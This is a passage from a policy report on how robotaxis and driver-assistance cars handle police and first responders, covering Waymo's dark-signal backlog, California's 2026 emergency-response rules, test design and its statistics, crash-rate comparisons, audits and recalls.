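Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

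The company's figures do not fully explain the backlog. Even if the cars had requested help at all 7,000 signals, 70 people spending 30 seconds on each request could have answered them all in 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted for hours. Perhaps most of the requests arrived together, or each took much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer people were on duty than the 70 Waymo reported two months later. The 7,000 also excludes any signals that the cars failed to get through.

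The California State Assembly counts 1,593 occasions on which a Waymo stopped for two minutes or more. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor personally contacted the company's chief executive.

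Stanford CIS points out that some taxis were also blocking each other. If the taxi in front is blocking the one behind, answering the rear taxi's request first won't get it moving. Staff who take requests one at a time from a general pool may not notice this, so somebody needs to look at the whole street and decide which vehicle should move first.

Waymo concluded that its cars had requested confirmation from remote staff too often. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. In effect, one notice of a power cut replaces a request at each junction, which should shorten the queue of requests considerably.

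It could also remove a useful check. According to Waymo, police were directing traffic by hand at some of the junctions that day. The four-way-stop rule does not apply there, because an officer's signals replace it. Before crossing on its own, a car should at least check that nobody is directing traffic in the junction. If it detects someone, it should still ask remote staff for help.

### Police and firefighters at the scene

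The officer standing in front of a vehicle often knows best what it should do. If the vehicle does not respond to hand signals, the officer can telephone the company, talk to remote staff through a link in the vehicle, or get in and drive, but each of these takes time.

A telephone call might take 90 seconds even if it goes well: 30 to get an answer, 30 to explain which vehicle is in the way and 30 for remote staff to move it (the last two figures are guesses). Four blocked taxis would take six minutes if the officer dealt with them one by one. During that time the officer cannot direct traffic properly. A dispatcher could make the call instead, but would have to rely on the officer's radio description.

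A voice link in the vehicle lets an officer talk to remote staff without looking up a number or explaining which taxi is causing the trouble. But the officer has to walk up to the vehicle, which may be unwise on a motorway, and a siren or a running fire engine can make the conversation hard to follow. The link is most useful if remote staff can already see the scene, so that they understand an instruction such as "follow me round the hose".

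Sometimes the fastest way to move the vehicle is to drive it by hand. On the night of the Austin shooting, a police officer drove a Waymo out of an ambulance's path. This requires a steering wheel, someone who knows how to switch off the automated system, and a colleague to take over whatever that person was doing. By December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, but the training helps only if someone who received it is at the scene and remembers it.

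Officers sometimes use none of these methods. On Interstate 280, they improvised a block with their patrol cars and did not involve Waymo's remote staff, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. This is understandable, because a call answered in 30 seconds is of little use when the vehicle will reach the gap in five seconds.

### California's 2026 rules

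California now limits how long responders should have to wait. Its legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The main provisions for driverless cars took effect on 1 July. The table is based on the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Provision | What the company must do | What the text leaves open |
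|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Answer within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation | How soon the vehicle must move |
| Voice link for responders near the vehicle | Connect them to such staff within 30 seconds | How soon the vehicle must move |
| Emergency geofencing message | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | How soon the vehicles must be out |
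| Override system, if the vehicle has one | Let police and firefighters use it, and train them | What to do with a vehicle that has none |
| Notice of noncompliance | Send it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent | What penalty follows |

The 30-second limit would have made an obvious difference in San Francisco, where one caller waited more than 50 minutes. To meet it during a power cut, companies will need staff who answer only emergency calls. If the same staff also handle routine requests from the vehicles, a backlog of those requests will quickly delay emergency calls.

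Remote staff must also be able to "immobilize" the vehicle, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Because the text joins these abilities with "or", a company could literally comply by being able only to hold the vehicle still, which doesn't help when it is blocking an ambulance. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, and the department could fix it by asking for all three abilities, at least for vehicles that a person can drive.

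The sender of an emergency geofencing message can identify the area with just a street address or junction. Dispatchers may send it, so the officer at the crash does not have to. The message applies to the whole fleet at once, so it should take far less time than a separate call for each taxi.

The two-minute limit covers only the company's order to its fleet. A taxi travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could reach the scene before it receives the order. Someone must also decide to send the message, which is unlikely to be anyone's first priority after a serious crash. A fixed area is poorly suited to a rolling roadblock, which moves with the traffic.

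In California, an officer can report a driverless vehicle for a traffic violation, such as ignoring a hand signal, by issuing a notice of noncompliance. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration papers or hands it to a company representative, and the company must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In other cases, the officer sends copies to both the company and the DMV. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that fails to forward a notice in time may lose its permit or have it restricted.

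The violation carries no set penalty, as the California State Assembly notes, whereas a human driver would face a fine. The notices may still be useful as a record, because if officers file them consistently, the department will learn about missed hand signals that never led to a crash. But filling in a form takes more of an officer's time, and some officers will not bother if they never hear what came of it.

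Under its older rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now restrict where and when a company's vehicles operate and how many of them can operate, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The November ban on driverless Waymos on freeways appears to be a use of this power.

The rules also require remote staff to hold a driving licence, which the department has confirmed can be foreign, and to be able to follow instructions from first responders. Companies must tell the department their average and maximum connection delays, which Tesla and Aurora would not give the senator. They don't have to report how often remote staff intervene, either in this part of the application or in their regular reports on deployed vehicles.

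Other states are also tightening their rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis there blocked first responders.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) listed access to "manual vehicle override systems" among the highlights of its new rules. The rules themselves require access only if the vehicle has such a system. They also allow vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals if they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption from them.

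Zoox already operates a robotaxi with no steering wheel, under a federal exemption for demonstrations. Removing the controls leaves more room for passengers and prevents them from grabbing the wheel. But if a robotaxi like this had blocked the ambulance in Austin, the officer could not have driven it away.

Zoox says that its remote staff only give guidance and never drive its vehicles. This kind of help depends on the connection and the vehicle's own software. It may work well when the system is working properly but can't determine how to proceed. If the vehicle has stopped because its software or sensors have failed, or because the mobile network is down, it may have to wait for a tow truck.

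Tesla's limited form of remote driving would help with some software problems, but not with a lost connection. If the connection is lost, responders need something they can use at the vehicle. The 2024 law, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes an override system as one that lets "someone physically present" move the vehicle. It does not mention a steering wheel, so a small controller that plugs into the vehicle, or a panel behind a locked flap, might qualify if it let a firefighter roll the vehicle a few metres at walking pace.

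A controller of this kind would need protection against thieves and pranksters, and it could not help if the brakes or motor had failed. It would also have to work the same way on every make of vehicle, since a firefighter can't be expected to remember a different procedure for each company. California could require such a controller by deleting the words "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" from its provision on override systems and setting a minimum standard for what the system must do.

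## Testing whether the arrangement works

A city or regulator deciding whether to accept an automated vehicle will usually get a low crash rate and the company's account of its own procedures as evidence. Neither shows how often the vehicle fails when an officer is directing traffic. Measuring that requires a test programme designed for such scenes, and even several hundred encounters give only a rough estimate.

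### Four stages of testing

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three basic ways to test a whole driving system: simulation, a closed course and public roads. A test programme for crash scenes could use all three, then add closely monitored service.

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and cannot hurt anyone. Testers could combine five gestures, four light levels, three kinds of clothing, four periods during which traffic hides the officer, and five layouts of the wrecks. That makes 1,200 versions of the crash, some of them close to the one on 8 May. Simulation is good at exposing faulty logic, such as dropping an order to stop once the officer is out of view. But a simulated officer moves only in ways a programmer imagined, and a simulated lens may be cleaner than a real one, so a failure in simulation is more informative than a pass.

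Real officers can take part in tests on a closed track. If 12 officers from several forces each directed the vehicle 25 times, the testers would have 300 encounters. The testers should tell the officers what the traffic needs to do, but not which gestures to use. In some runs a bystander should wave, or an officer should stand in the road writing a ticket, to check whether the vehicle mistakes either for traffic direction. In others a lorry should pass between the officer and the vehicle.

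Track tests of a Level 3 car also need to use ordinary drivers who have been watching a film for an hour and don't know when the takeover request will come. These drivers will still expect something to happen, so they will probably respond faster than owners on a familiar commute.

In tests on public roads, a trained driver supervises and corrects the system. The cars meet real scenes, but rarely. At the invented rate used earlier, one trip in 10,000 passing an officer, 100 cars making 20 trips a day would need about four years to meet 300 officers. Sending the cars to parades and stadiums would speed this up, but those scenes are better organised than the first minutes after a crash. The supervising driver may also brake before anyone learns what the car would have done. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, within the limits of simulation.

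Only putting the vehicles into service shows the true mix of scenes they will encounter, and by then failures affect the public. The operator should start with a small fleet and decide in advance which results would stop the service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a system is ready by assessing the risk that remains in a new deployment. Someone then has to check that assessment against what happens on the road.

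Testing the arrangement requires records from outside the vehicle, because a silent failure may leave no entry in the vehicle's own logs. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports of Waymos passing school buses came mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. Police cameras and dispatch records could provide similar evidence at crash scenes. An auditor could match emergency calls against the fleet's locations and review every encounter.

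### A measure for each link

Each step between the officer's signal and a clear road needs its own measure, because one overall score would not show what to fix.

| Link | Measure | Count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the scene | Share of all scenes met in which the vehicle complied, slowed or asked for help because of the scene | Scenes at night, in smoke or with a hidden officer |
| Following the instruction | Share of encounters in which the vehicle did what the officer wanted until released | "Stop" taken as "go" |
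| Asking for help | Needless requests per 1,000 km | Requests with no visible cause |
| Taking over | Time by which 99% of drivers have steered or braked deliberately | Drivers who never respond |
| Staying out of the way | Seconds per scene for which the vehicle blocks responders | The longest single blockage |
| Remote answers | Share of answers about emergency scenes that were wrong | Wrong answers that let the vehicle go |

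The total number of scenes has to come from outside the vehicle, since the vehicle cannot count those it failed to notice. A second person has to review the recordings to judge the remote assistants' answers. Companies may resist providing these data. Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on people. Whoever approves the vehicle can make these data a condition of approval.

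A low average delay can hide a few dangerously long ones. Suppose that system A blocks responders for 20 seconds at each of 1,000 scenes, while system B blocks them for 5 seconds at 990 scenes and for ten minutes at the other ten. B's average is about 11 seconds, just over half of A's, despite the ten long delays.

The slowest takeovers are especially hard to measure. A test with 58 drivers, about as many as in the larger takeover experiments described earlier, has a 44% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%. Testers need 299 drivers to have a 95% chance. Testing 30 people ten times each doesn't give the same chance, because someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again.

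### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vehicle gets through 300 encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Encounters without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
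|---|---|
| 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

An arrangement with a perfect score on the track could therefore still fail in one of every 100 encounters. At that rate, a fleet that meets 2,600 officers a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, would have 26 failures a year.

Testers can allow some failures and still support the same 1% limit, but they need about 475 encounters to allow one failure and about 630 to allow two. They have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Otherwise, they could keep testing until the result looks acceptable. A test that allows no failures also rejects some good systems. A vehicle that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300.

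All these figures assume that encounters are independent, which 25 runs with the same officer on the same track are not. Statisticians correct for this roughly by dividing the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results at one scene are. With 30 scenes, ten runs at each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 encounters provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the possible failure rate rises to about 5%. Testing at 30 new scenes would provide more information than another 300 runs at the old ones.

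The mix of scenes matters as well. If only 30 of the 300 encounters were at night, the vehicle could still fail at nearly one in ten night scenes. A buyer whose city has many night-time crashes should ask for the night-time figure and pay less attention to the total.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. If the 300 encounters were spread evenly over six versions, the current version has only 50, so its failure rate could still be as high as almost 6%. Pooling the versions is reasonable only if the updates did not change how the vehicle behaves around police, and nobody can be sure of that with a large learned model. Koopman makes a related point that if the school bus failures began with new software, the older software's safe miles did not predict them.

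A practical compromise is to repeat the full simulation set after every update, along with a smaller track test that includes every scene the vehicle has ever failed. Evidence from earlier versions then still counts, but less than evidence from the current one.

### Crash rates and conduct at emergency scenes

The evidence on ordinary crashes is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes.

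IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check. The insurers' researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

| Type of crash | Counted by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
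| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Likely to be reported to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. It found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

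The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. During the study period, Waymo did not operate driverless vehicles on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Its cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. This is a good answer because the airbag and injury figures fall by about the same amount.

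The mileage is still too low to compare deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four road deaths over the same distance. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so there is no comparable crash rate for them.

These results are consistent with the failures at emergency scenes, because a taxi that blocks an ambulance or drives past an officer usually hits nothing and so isn't included in a crash count. Waymo also includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so the comparison would omit a crash in which a taxi made an ambulance swerve into a parked car.

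Even the emergency-scene failures that cause crashes are too few to change the total noticeably. At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's fleet would have about 140 injury crashes a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fleet met 2,600 officers a year, failed to obey one in ten, and injured someone in one of every 100 failures. The 260 failures would add two or three injury crashes, an increase of less than 2%.

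The news site Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. He is right about crash risk, but those data barely cover how the vehicles behave at emergency scenes. For now, videos and recall filings are some of the best evidence of that behavior.

### What TÜV SÜD reviewed

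In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its first-responder programme and found it consistent with industry standards. TÜV SÜD assessed the programme against SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024), which recommends what a company's plan for dealing with first responders should contain. The document covers only Levels 4 and 5, so it offers no guidance on the driver of a Level 3 car.

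Meeting this standard mainly shows that a company has a suitable plan. That has some value, because responders benefit from training and a reliable contact. But the industry wrote the standard, and Waymo says it spent years helping shape the industry's best practices.

TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the vehicle could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Waymo's announcement does not give the number of runs, officers or failures. Even if there were 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. TÜV SÜD's finding could therefore still be correct despite the later failures in service, because showing that a vehicle can recognise instructions is much weaker than showing that it nearly always follows them.

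Waymo (2025) announced two further audits in November 2025. One was the audit of remote assistance mentioned earlier. The other used policy documents and staff interviews to examine how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that its system is safe enough to deploy. Two months later, a remote agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. An audit of training and procedures can easily miss such an error, since one wrong answer in 1,000 would probably not turn up during a short visit.

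A buyer should ask for TÜV SÜD's full report and, above all, ask how many track encounters there were, how they varied and which software version the vehicle was running.

### Planned federal guidance and standards

The United States does not yet require a test for any of this. In a March 2026 speech, *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison announced that NHTSA was working towards minimum performance standards for the competence of automated driving systems. He added that no government had yet managed to write requirements objective enough for a US vehicle safety standard.

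Voluntary guidance should come sooner. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out a plan to publish draft chapters one at a time, take comments for a year and combine the chapters into a replacement for the 2017 guidance. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech at the end of July, Morrison listed emergency responder interactions, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash among the topics.

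NHTSA is setting up a three-year programme with SAE, called ASCEND, to work towards the binding standard. The programme is due to develop competency standards in its first year. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) puts its budget at $5 million. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website scheduled an advance notice, an early request for comments, for October 2026, so a binding rule is probably years away.

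The agenda requires tests to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", which will be difficult when testing responses to police signals. A mechanical dummy that raises its arm the same way each time would make the test repeatable, but developers could tune their software to it. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the range of gestures and scenes and drawing the actual test from it at random.

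A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards, according to Mondaq. California has already passed SB 1246, which allows local penalties for blocking emergency operations and expands reporting. Most of its requirements apply from July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

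### Fixing faults by recall

Until a standard exists, NHTSA mostly relies on recalls after deployment. This approach is defensible because no test programme can include every scene, and a fleet operator can send a correction to every vehicle within weeks. NHTSA can also act against a dangerous defect without waiting for a specific standard. Delay also does harm if the vehicles crash less than people do. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled early and late deployment and found that starting early could prevent more harm, even with a system only slightly safer than human drivers.

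The main objection is that the public encounters a fault before the regulator does, and that the first fix may not work. Koopman counts two failed attempts to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record on this was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Similarly, more cars entered closed lanes after the update in Waymo's freeway recall. Morrison himself said in July that it was unfair to "play whack-a-mole" with enforcement while staying silent about what NHTSA expects.

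The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 5 November on speeding up recalls and completing more of them. Slow and incomplete recalls are a problem with privately owned cars, whose owners may ignore a recall notice. With a robotaxi fleet, the harder problem is establishing that the new software works.

The RAND argument supports running a fleet that is safer overall, but not running it everywhere while a known fault remains. A company can keep most of its service and withdraw only from the conditions in which its vehicles fail. Koopman suggests a points system, like the one for human drivers, that would force such a withdrawal after repeated dangerous violations. NHTSA already has a comparable power over Zoox. In July it authorised the company to deploy its robotaxi commercially, under operating conditions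 that the agency can change.

Recalls would be a better safeguard if a regulator treated the repaired software as a new system for the types of scenes it had failed to handle. The vehicle would have to pass the simulation and track tests again, with officers who had not appeared in its earlier tests, and then handle those scenes under supervision before doing so without a driver again.
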